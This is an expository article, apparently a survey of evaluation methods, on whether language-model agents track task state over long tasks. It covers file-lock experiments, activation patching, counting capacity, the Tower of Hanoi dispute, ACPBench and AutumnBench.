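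The ranges come from three versions of the reasoning condition, which kept different amounts of the agent's earlier reasoning in the prompt. Deleting all of it after each turn still left Qwen3-8B at 1.9%, so most of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task correctly in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the reasoning agents were not simply avoiding risk. The direct agent checked files almost twice as often as the reasoning agents did, so it was not failing to check.

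To query the state, Mouseli and Moayedi added a question to saved histories, asking whether a given file was currently locked. They did not wait for the model to choose a word. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

*s* = log *p*(locked) − log *p*(unlocked).

If the model gives "locked" a probability of 0.8 and "unlocked" 0.2, then *s* = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A score of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability, and a negative score means it gives "unlocked" the higher probability.

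They summarised these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. Suppose two locked files score 2 and 0.5, and two unlocked files score 1 and −1. The locked file scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means unlocked files tend to score higher. A general bias towards one word does not affect AUROC, so a model that always says "locked" could still have a high AUROC if it is more confident when the file is locked.

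Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.87 over all files. Its AUROC was 0.99 when no flip had occurred since the last written value, but 0.28, well below chance, when an odd number of flips had made that value wrong. In those cases, the model was mostly repeating the outdated value. Its own reasoning raised the AUROC for them to 0.77. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC for the same cases was 0.56 with or without reasoning, although reasoning greatly reduced its violations.

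### Does the action follow a change?

A good answer about the state matters little if the agent's next command ignores it, so Mouseli and Moayedi measured how much a new event changes what the agent does. They chose histories in which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked, for example by writing "beta.log is unlocked". They made two copies of each history. In one copy, the latest message announced that the file's lock had flipped, so the note was wrong in that copy only.

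Update sensitivity is the average change in whether the agent moves the file, counted as positive when the change fits the new lock state. An agent should move the file less often after a flip that locks it and more often after a flip that unlocks it. A value of 1 means that every decision changed in the right direction, and 0 means that there was no net response. Each model had 75 histories of each kind.

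Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 histories where it was still unlocked, and in 31 of the same histories after a flip had locked it. In the other group, it moved the file in 3 histories where it was still locked and in 9 after a flip had unlocked it. The update sensitivity was

(36 − 31 + 9 − 3) / 150 ≈ 0.07.

With reasoning, the first pair of counts became 52 and 21, and the second became 0 and 19, which gives

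(52 − 21 + 19 − 0) / 150 ≈ 0.33.

Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Even a perfect agent might not reach 1, because moving that file is not always the best next command. After a flip that locked the file, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning often checked it, which is sensible but not counted by the measure.

The agent's own notes could do harm. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 of 75 histories when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. Even with reasoning, it did so in 21 of 75. In all 21, the same file had been flipped earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its written reasoning that the file was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with the old one, so they reran the test with each event labelled by the command it followed. Unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13, but the labels did not help when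 the agent did not reason. At least some of these failures therefore came from difficulty telling similar events apart rather than ignorance of what a flip does.

### What the reasoning contributes

Reasoning might help because it gives the network more text to process before it acts, because it keeps the task in view, or because it contains the correct lock values. To separate these explanations, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories per model and changed only the text just before the command. The table shows the share of attempts that targeted a locked file.

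| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| An accurate table of the state | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |

These rates are not comparable with those from the full episodes, because the histories were selected differently and the model always gave its most probable command. Within the table, the result for filler dots suggests that extra length alone is not enough. The reasoning from another episode was fluent and about the right kind of task, but it described different locks. Its failure suggests that text does not help just because it is relevant.

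The state table tests whether reasoning helps only by supplying the correct state. It listed every file's lock status and location immediately before the command, and the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's answers rose to 1. Yet almost a third of the model's attempts still targeted files that the table listed as locked, so an agent can evidently have the correct state and not apply the rule. The table also made the model check less and move more, which raised total violations from 21 to 32.

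Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped reasoning between histories. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started locked, and had the model reason about each. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file when it was locked and moved it in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked. When the model was given the history with the locked file but the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs. The command followed the reasoning even though the history contradicted it, which rules out the possibility that the reasoning was only a commentary on a decision the history had already fixed.

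The swap also worked for Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had flipped once since the start. It made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B in that case, because its own reasoning seldom led it to move the file in either version.

In a narrower edit, Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in a finished piece of reasoning and left the rest, including the plan, unchanged. The model's answers about the state shifted towards the edited value, but whether it moved the file changed in only one pair. In one example, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but kept the instruction not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The command appears to depend more on the conclusion about what to do than on the stated lock value.

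### Right answers and wrong actions

When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last value written in the history was "locked", and no flip had followed. The model answered state queries almost perfectly in cases of this kind. Losing track of the flips therefore cannot explain most of its unsafe commands.

One explanation is that the model uses different information to answer a question than to choose a command. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by intervening on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They again used two histories that differed only in one starting lock. While the model processed one history, they replaced its activations at selected words with those from the other and measured how much of the difference in output this produced. When Qwen3-8B chose a command, replacing the activations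 at the words of the history that followed the starting value produced up to 57% of the difference. When it answered the question about the state, the same replacement produced at most 19% in the middle layers of the network, while replacing the activations at the words of the question produced up to 72%.

The comparison is imperfect because an answer is a single word and a command is longer. But it suggests that the question partly prompts the model to look up the state, which it may not do when it chooses a command. Copying the run keeps the question from affecting the original agent, but the question can still change what the copy does.

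The gap between knowing and acting also appears outside this file system. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents procurement projects in which they had to do each step once and in order. They tested a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of Qwen3-8B, without reasoning at each turn. It completed 38% of projects when it had only the conversation to go on, and 55% when it also had an always accurate checklist of finished and blocked steps. In one recorded case, an agent wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, and then repeated the step. Success was 84% when, instead of providing the checklist, a program kept track of the steps and told the agent what their state implied for the current request, such as that a step was already done.

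Shang and colleagues found something similar for risk. Models generally acted more safely when they identified the danger in their reasoning, but one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, acted unsafely about half the time even when it had spelled out the consequences.

### What a state query can establish

When the history does not state a fact's current value and the last written value is out of date, a correct answer shows that the system can work out the current state when asked. If the system then acts wrongly, the evaluator has reason to look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in how the system applies the rule or in what it takes the goal to be. However, a correct answer does not show that the system used the state when choosing its action. On the lamp task, a system could answer "off" and then press the switch anyway.

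A wrong answer may mean that the system has lost the state, or that it holds the information in a form that guides its actions but not its answers. The evidence for a lost state is stronger when the system's action reflects the same mistake. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B showed this pattern on files whose lock had flipped once. It acted as if the flip had never happened, moving the file in 17 of 122 histories where it was now locked and in only 4 where it was now unlocked.

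A state query is most useful when paired with an action taken from the same saved point in the task. The evaluator asks one copy of the system about the state and lets another copy act, then repeats both after adding an event that changes the state. If the answer changes and the action does not, the system can report the change but is not acting on it.

Developers can also build the connection into the system. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to list claims about the environment, each with a label from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another to act on that list instead of the full history. An evaluator can therefore read the same list that the acting model uses. On text adventure games, two small models trained this way had average success rates 14.5 and 5.3 percentage points higher than the same models trained by reinforcement learning to output actions directly.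 The file-lock results are still a warning, because an acting model can misuse an accurate list.

The exact figures from Mouseli and Moayedi may not hold for other systems. They come from four files, short episodes and two small models that differed on several results, and some comparisons rest on a few dozen attempts. The prompt always contained the whole history, whereas many agents work from a shortened version. Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning reduced violations at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but nobody has run the experiment on a leading model. Agents that reason before every action may also show a smaller gap between the state they can see and what they do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the differences between the conversation, the checklist and the direct instructions shrank when the large model reasoned at every turn.

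## Measuring how long a system can keep track

State queries show whether a system knows the state at one moment, but not how long it can keep track of the state. A test score doesn't measure this either, because it depends on the run lengths the evaluator chose. Suppose a system tracks the lamp correctly for fourteen presses and then guesses. It scores 100% on runs of up to ten presses, but about 75% on a test with one run of each length from 1 to 28. The number of presses it can track is more informative than either score.

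### How errors add up

If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, 100 steps are free of errors 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps *H* that a system can complete with success rate *s*:

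*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a success rate of one half, *H* is 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between these two systems, although one can work ten times as long as the other.

Under these assumptions, success declines gradually as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 80% of 22-step tasks, and its success rate falls to 20% only at 160 steps. Another system might succeed almost every time up to 65 steps and almost never beyond 73. Both systems reach 50% success at the same task length, but the first makes occasional slips that could come at any step, while the second seems to reach a limit.

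### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, looked for such limits by showing models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asking how many there were. Like a press of the lamp's switch, each item changes the running total without recording it. Because the items look the same, even a model that has recorded "forty so far" can't find the fortieth item again. Dai and Fan call keeping this kind of running summary "task modeling", and they propose counting as its simplest case.

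Dai and Fan asked each model once at every length, starting from one, with tools switched off, and accepted only the exact number. The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first error. They therefore fit two success rates to all the answers, one above 50% up to a cutoff length and one below 50% beyond it. They define the model's counting capacity as the cutoff that makes the observed answers most probable.

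Suppose an evaluator tests a model at lengths 1 to 16. The model is right at every length up to 8 except 4, and wrong at every length from 9 on except 11. With a cut after 8, the best-fitting rates are 7/8 and 1/8, and the probability of this exact record is

(7/8)⁷ × (1/8) × (1/8) × (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.0024.

With a cut after 3, just before the first mistake, the record has a probability of 0.00017, and no other cut gives a higher probability than the cut after 8. With a single rate of one half for the whole record, the probability is 0.000015. Two rates can fit almost any record a little better than one, so Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it multiplies the record's probability by more than the number of lengths tested. The cut after 8 makes the record 158 times as probable as a single rate does, and 16 lengths were tested, so the model's counting capacity is 8.

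### How far models can count

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. Some scans ended because the model reached its output limit. In all the others, the model lost count, at a median of 50 items. The highest capacity was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

Success typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch a tenth as long as the capacity itself. If errors were independent, that stretch would be twice the length at which success falls to 50%. The median capacity was 35 for four models released in 2023 and 56 for models released in 2026. Over the same period, the median amount of text a model could take in grew from about 12,000 tokens (the pieces software splits text into) to a million. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

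Some models lose only part of the number. Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit, at odd lengths up to 479, it was right 233 times out of 240. The last digit shows whether a number is odd or even, so this model could probably say whether the lamp was on long after it had lost track of the number of presses.

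Capacity also depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. An ability to count abstract items would not depend on punctuation. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), while differences in how the sequence was written accounted for 6%. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. Reports of capacity therefore need to state which symbols were used, and rankings of similar models may change with the symbols.

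### Why reasoning rarely helps

In 77 pairs of measurements, each comparing one model with reasoning on and off, turning reasoning on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen of the reasoning runs had hit the output limit, but quadrupling the limit raised the median change only from zero to one item.

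Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the answer did not follow from the written reasoning. Many models copied the sequence and then counted their own copy. One counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string.

Reasoning works better when a model can write down an intermediate result and find its place in the text again, as it can in the following two tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of 89, correctly followed chains of up to 299 links in which each word pointed to another. In a task where objects swap places, reasoning extended the history that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6.

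### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan trained a simple probe to read the count from the activations of the six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Within each model's capacity, the probe's rounded reading in the early layers matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. Past that capacity, the reading in the first layer they examined still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the reading in the last layer fell. The network therefore retains some information about the count that is not reflected in its answer.

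To find out which activations affect the answer, the researchers replaced those at the last 8 to 12 items with activations from a sequence of a different length. In three models, the answer then often continued from the other sequence's count, and did so exactly in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. But when they changed only the value that the probe had read at the end of the prompt, the answer stayed the same.

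Making the same replacement in the object-swapping task shifted one model's answers towards the other history. When that model reasoned before answering, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases, but a row of identical items contains nothing comparable to reread.

### What a counting limit means for agents

Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with 66 benchmarks. After they allowed for general capability, the strongest positive relation was with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The correlation was 0.74 across 24 models, and it remained significant after they corrected for the number of benchmarks searched. However, adding counting capacity to an index of general capability did not reliably improve predictions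 of the horizon.

Counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, while scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose. This suggests caution in using counting to judge other abilities. Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is either necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

An agent with a code tool can count a stored sequence exactly, whatever its model's capacity, but it must first get the sequence into the tool. When Dai and Fan told two models to copy the items into a tool call, the copies were exact only up to 420 and 448 items. In longer sequences, one model dropped whole blocks and the other repeated some. An agent that gives the tool a file name instead avoids these copying errors.

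A tool also helps only with quantities that someone has thought to record. Dai and Fan are more concerned with summaries that nobody writes down, such as what all the results of a research project, including the failed experiments, suggest together. No one has yet tested whether a short counting capacity limits that kind of work.

### The dispute over puzzles

A similar collapse had already caused a public argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and checked every move with a simulator. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond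 some size they almost never succeeded. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Long solutions could exceed the output limit, and one model had stopped and written that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues had also included unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. These cases had six or more pairs and a boat for three. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models wrote correct ones, though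 there were few trials.

The objection that models lacked room for their answers is weak for the puzzle sizes at which the collapse began. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. Eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues report in their revised paper that the first error in those puzzles came at around move 40 of 255. The objection about unsolvable cases was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They replied that models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. The programs are not strong evidence either way, because a model can recall the Hanoi algorithm from textbooks without being able to track the disks.

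Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They removed the obstacle of output length by asking for a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Difficulty in River Crossing depended more on how few routes led to a solution than on how many moves the solution took.

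Part of the apparent collapse comes from measuring size in disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A system with a constant 99% chance of getting each move right would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. But a constant error rate cannot explain everything. It would put the first error at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

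Newer models have a higher limit. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved the Hanoi puzzle at a level where the accuracy of all the other models tested had collapsed.

### Telling the causes apart

A failed run can have several causes. An evaluator can usually tell them apart by finding the first wrong move and then changing one condition at a time.

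| Cause | What the record shows | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost state | A move that is impossible in the true state | Giving the current state before each move |
| No room left | Correct moves up to the output limit | A higher limit, or a restart from the last state |
| Declining to continue | Correct moves, then a stop well below the limit | Asking for a few moves at a time |
| No plan | Legal moves that go in circles | Supplying the algorithm |
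| No solution | Failure on every attempt | Checking the puzzle with a solver beforehand |

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear example of a model losing track of a puzzle's state. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Hanoi puzzle, then tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It kept making invalid moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, in most runs the models made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

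A system can also make an illegal move by misapplying the rule to a state it has tracked correctly. Asking it for the state at that point can help reveal this.

### Supplying the plan

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models only had to look up a number and add it. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

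Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption behind *p*ᵗ. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

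The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A sum can be computed in any order, so the task is easier than one where each step depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in realistic settings.

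They read the failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* as failures of execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a deeper limitation. This result fits both views. It suggests that the models did not fail because they lacked a plan, but a system that cannot carry out a plan it has been given still lacks part of a task model.

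Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for such failures. Small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of its text accumulate as the text grows, and the output goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, with two directions in which an error can push the output, the success rate at length *c* is

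1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)),

where *r* is a noise rate. If success is 50% at 100 steps, it is 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200. Independent errors with the same halfway point would give 71% and 25%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. One task asked for the first *c* moves of a Hanoi puzzle that always had ten disks, which let them vary the length without changing the puzzle. The prompt supplied the algorithm, and shuffled disk labels kept models from recalling a known solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the formula fitted the curve well. But a good fit with two adjustable numbers is only indirect evidence for the mechanism, and the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition. It did fit once the prompt prescribed a method, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

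Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, went further and removed the model's need to remember anything. They supplied the strategy and made a separate call to the model for each move, giving it only the current state. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where red and blue pieces must swap sides along a row, most steps were almost free of errors, but in larger puzzles the model failed more than half the time on a few particular steps. Since it had both the strategy and the state, it must have been misapplying the strategy. Taking a vote among repeated answers did not help on these steps, because the model kept making the same mistake, but having it work several moves ahead often helped. The hard steps differed between models.

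An average over steps can hide a problem like this. Suppose a run has 195 steps, the length of Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces of each colour, and a model gets 194 of them right 99.9% of the time and one of them right 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 99.4%, so *p*ᵗ would predict success in about 33% of runs, but the true figure is 8%. Measuring accuracy separately at each step would reveal the weak one.

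Execution also matters in less artificial work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had agents choose one of four kinds of plan, then ran each plan with a program designed for that kind. Agents that wrote a plan and carried it out in the usual step-by-step way succeeded on 48% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld and 36% of real software problems. The new method raised those rates to 92% and 44%. Poor execution therefore explains many of the household failures that looked like poor planning, but most of the software failures remained.

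## Testing whether it can predict what an action will do

To keep track of a task, a system must know what each action does to the state. An evaluator can test this by asking the system to predict an action's result, then carrying out or simulating the action and comparing the result with the prediction. The lamp example is too simple for most of these questions, because a press is always possible and always changes the only fact there is to track.

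### Seven questions about a ferry

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides questions about actions into seven tasks, partly because reaching a goal doesn't necessarily show that an agent can plan. Its questions are generated from 13 planning domains written in a formal language, so a program can work out the right answers.

In this language a state is a set of true facts, and each action *a* comes with three lists of facts. Everything in pre(*a*) must be true for the action to be possible. The action makes the facts in add(*a*) true and those in del(*a*) false, and leaves the rest alone. If the state is *s*, the next state is

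*t* = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means removing the deleted facts from *s* and putting in the added ones.

One of the domains involves a ferry. In a small version, the ferry holds one car and sails between a north and a south bank. The ferry starts empty at the north bank, with car A on the north bank and car B on the south bank. The goal is to get A to the south bank. A can board if it is on the same bank as the ferry and the ferry is empty. Boarding adds "A is on the ferry" and deletes "A is on the north bank" and "the ferry is empty".

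| Task | Question | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Is the action possible now? | A can board. B can't, because the ferry is on the other bank. |
| Progression | What will be true afterwards? | After A boards, the ferry is no longer empty, and B is still on the south bank. |
| Reachability | Can these facts ever be true? | The cars can swap banks, but they can't both be on the ferry. |
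| Action reachability | Can the action ever become possible? | B can board once the ferry has sailed south. |
| Validation | Does this sequence reach the goal? | "Board A, sail south, unload A" does. "Sail south, board A" fails at the second step. |
| Justification | Is the action needed? | If a plan begins by sailing south and back, both crossings can go, but neither can go alone. |
| Landmarks | What must happen in every plan? | A must be on the ferry at some point. B need not be. |

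Applicability and progression test knowledge of a single action most directly. The other tasks combine several predictions, so a wrong answer has more possible causes. A system might know what each action does and still call a state unreachable because it overlooked a route. Proving that a state is unreachable is also harder than proving that it is reachable, because it requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions rather than finding one that works.

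Kokel and colleagues tested models from 2024. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 78% and OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 87%. Their lowest scores on any one task were 53% and 63%. GPT-4o's lowest score was on validation, which involves checking a whole sequence of actions. The o1 models made no notable progress on yes-or-no questions. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they suggest that validation was harder than most of the other tasks.

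Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing than multiple-choice questions with four options. An evaluator can ask for every action currently possible on the ferry (boarding A and sailing south) or for the complete next state, and a program can check either answer.

### Changed and unchanged facts

Most actions leave most of the world unchanged, so a system can score well by predicting no change. The ferry example has nine possible facts: three about the ferry (at the north bank, at the south bank, empty) and three about each of the two cars (on the north bank, on the south bank, on board). Boarding car A changes three of them. A system that predicts no change is right about the other six and scores 67%. With twenty cars there are 63 facts and boarding still changes only three, so the same system scores 95%.

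To avoid this, Kokel and colleagues sort the facts into four sets by whether each is true before and after the action. When A boards, "B is on the south bank" stays true, "the ferry is empty" becomes false, "A is on the ferry" becomes true, and "B is on the north bank" stays false. They draw yes-or-no questions from every non-empty set. If the questions are split equally among all four sets, a system that always predicts no change gets only half of them right.

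Even with balanced questions, evaluators should report changed and unchanged facts separately. Suppose that in the version with twenty cars, a system adds "A is on the ferry" but deletes nothing. It is right about 61 of the 63 facts, or 97%, but has predicted only one of the three changes. Because it still treats the ferry as empty, it may next try to load a second car. Another system might make the opposite mistake and predict too many changes, such as every car on the north bank boarding with A. It would get all three real changes right but do badly on the unchanged facts.

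A stricter rule gives credit only if the entire next state is correct. This prevents a long list of unchanged facts from hiding an error, but a prediction with one wrong fact gets the same score as one with thirty, so the rule works best alongside the two separate scores.

### Programs and text worlds

Computer programs are a convenient way to test the same ability. A program's state is the values of its variables and the line due to run next, and running a line changes that state. The evaluator shows the system a program and asks what the program will output, or what value a variable will have after a given line, then runs the program to get the true answer. The evaluator can easily generate new programs, which makes it harder for the system to rely on memory.

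Asking about a program's variables reveals more than asking about its output. If a program prints only whether a total is even, a system whose total is off by two still gives the right answer. But most variables keep their values from one line to the next, so a system can score well by copying the previous values. If a line changes one of twenty variables, copying gets 95% of them right.

Lines of code that change something they don't mention make the most informative tests. In Python, the three lines `a = [1, 2]`, `b = a` and `b.append(3)` leave `a` holding three numbers, because the second line makes `a` and `b` two names for the same list. A system that matches each line to the variable named in it will predict that `a` still holds two. The evaluator has to switch off any tool that can run code, since the system could use it to get the answer instead of predicting it.

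In a text environment, the evaluator describes a situation and an action and asks for the next state. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might put an apple in the fridge and close the door. The apple's location and the door's state change at once, but the apple cools over the next few turns without further action. Delayed changes like this should be scored separately because no action description mentions them. A list of facts, such as each object's location and temperature, is also easier to score than a description, which could be correct in many different wordings. ALFWorld, the set of household tasks in the planning experiment described earlier, is one of Kokel and colleagues' 13 domains, so the formula for the next state can supply the answers there too.

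### Learning the rules first

In the tests so far, the evaluator supplies the rules or the system could have learned them in training. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can discover unfamiliar rules and then use them. In its protocol, WorldTest, a system first explores an environment with no time limit, goal or reward. It then receives a specific objective in a changed version of the environment. The score depends only on behaviour in this second stage, so the protocol can compare people with any kind of machine.

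AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, which include simple arcade games, growing plants and the strategy game Nim. Of these, 17 involve chance. While exploring, the player can click on a cell, press an arrow key, wait a step or reset the world to its starting state. The player knows what type of test will follow but not its details. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 tasks.

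In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a recording in which parts of the grid are hidden and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options. In change detection, one rule changes partway through play, and the player must identify the first step at which the world stopped following the old rules. Late answers earn partial credit, but early ones earn none. In planning, the player must make part of the grid match a given pattern and can no longer reset.

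Warrier and colleagues show how a system that could predict next states would approach each test. For a masked frame, it would simulate many possible runs from the known actions, discard those that conflict with the visible cells, and choose the option that appears most often in the remaining runs. For planning, it would simulate actions to find a route to the target.

Change detection is subtler, because in a world with some randomness a surprising event doesn't always mean that a rule has changed. The system would compare how surprising the new frame *x* is with how much surprise it should expect anyway, and report a change when

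−log *p*(*x*) > *κH*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability it gave the frame, *H* is the average surprise it expected, and *κ* is a threshold set in advance. Suppose the lamp's switch normally works 70% of the time. Using natural logarithms, a failed press has a surprise of 1.2 against an expected 0.61, about twice as much. If the switch normally works 99% of the time, a failure has a surprise of 4.6 against an expected 0.056, about 80 times as much. A threshold of 10 would flag only the second failure.

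### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and had each problem attempted 20 times. They compared the participants with five reasoning models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People scored 90.2%, and o3, the best of the five models, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 19.8% on change detection, 44.2% on masked frames and 55.8% on planning.

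The human figure is higher than a typical person's score would be, because the researchers took the 80th-percentile score of the 20 attempts at each problem to exclude people who weren't trying. On a problem marked only right or wrong, this gives full marks if about a quarter of the attempts succeed, while each model had only one attempt. People also watched a moving picture, while the models read lists of colour names, so some of the gap may come from perception. But these advantages would have to be very large to explain a 50-point gap.

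Opus 4.6's best score was on planning, the test where luck helps most. An agent that pressed keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning goal about 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the worlds. On masked frames, guessing among the six options gives 17%. Opus 4.6's masked-frame score is therefore better evidence that it can predict what an action will do than its higher planning score.

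The researchers attribute the gap to two differences. The first is in how people and models experiment. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar moves after a reset, as someone would to check whether the same actions have the same effect. During exploration, people triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules, while the models triggered between 69% and 83%.

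The second difference is that models often kept relying on the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after noticing that the test contradicted those rules, especially on masked frames.

Neither explanation is established. Four of the five models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were only 0.31 to 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more of the rules than o3 but scored lower. As Warrier and colleagues acknowledge, showing that resets cause better learning would take an experiment that changes how often players use them.

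They also built an agent that had the worlds' true rules in a simulator, but it still scored below people on all three tests. Its method was limited, since it looked for changes by acting at random and planned no more than ten steps ahead. Still, its scores show that accurate prediction isn't enough to do well. A player also has to choose actions that would expose a changed rule, or find a long plan.

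### Games without instructions

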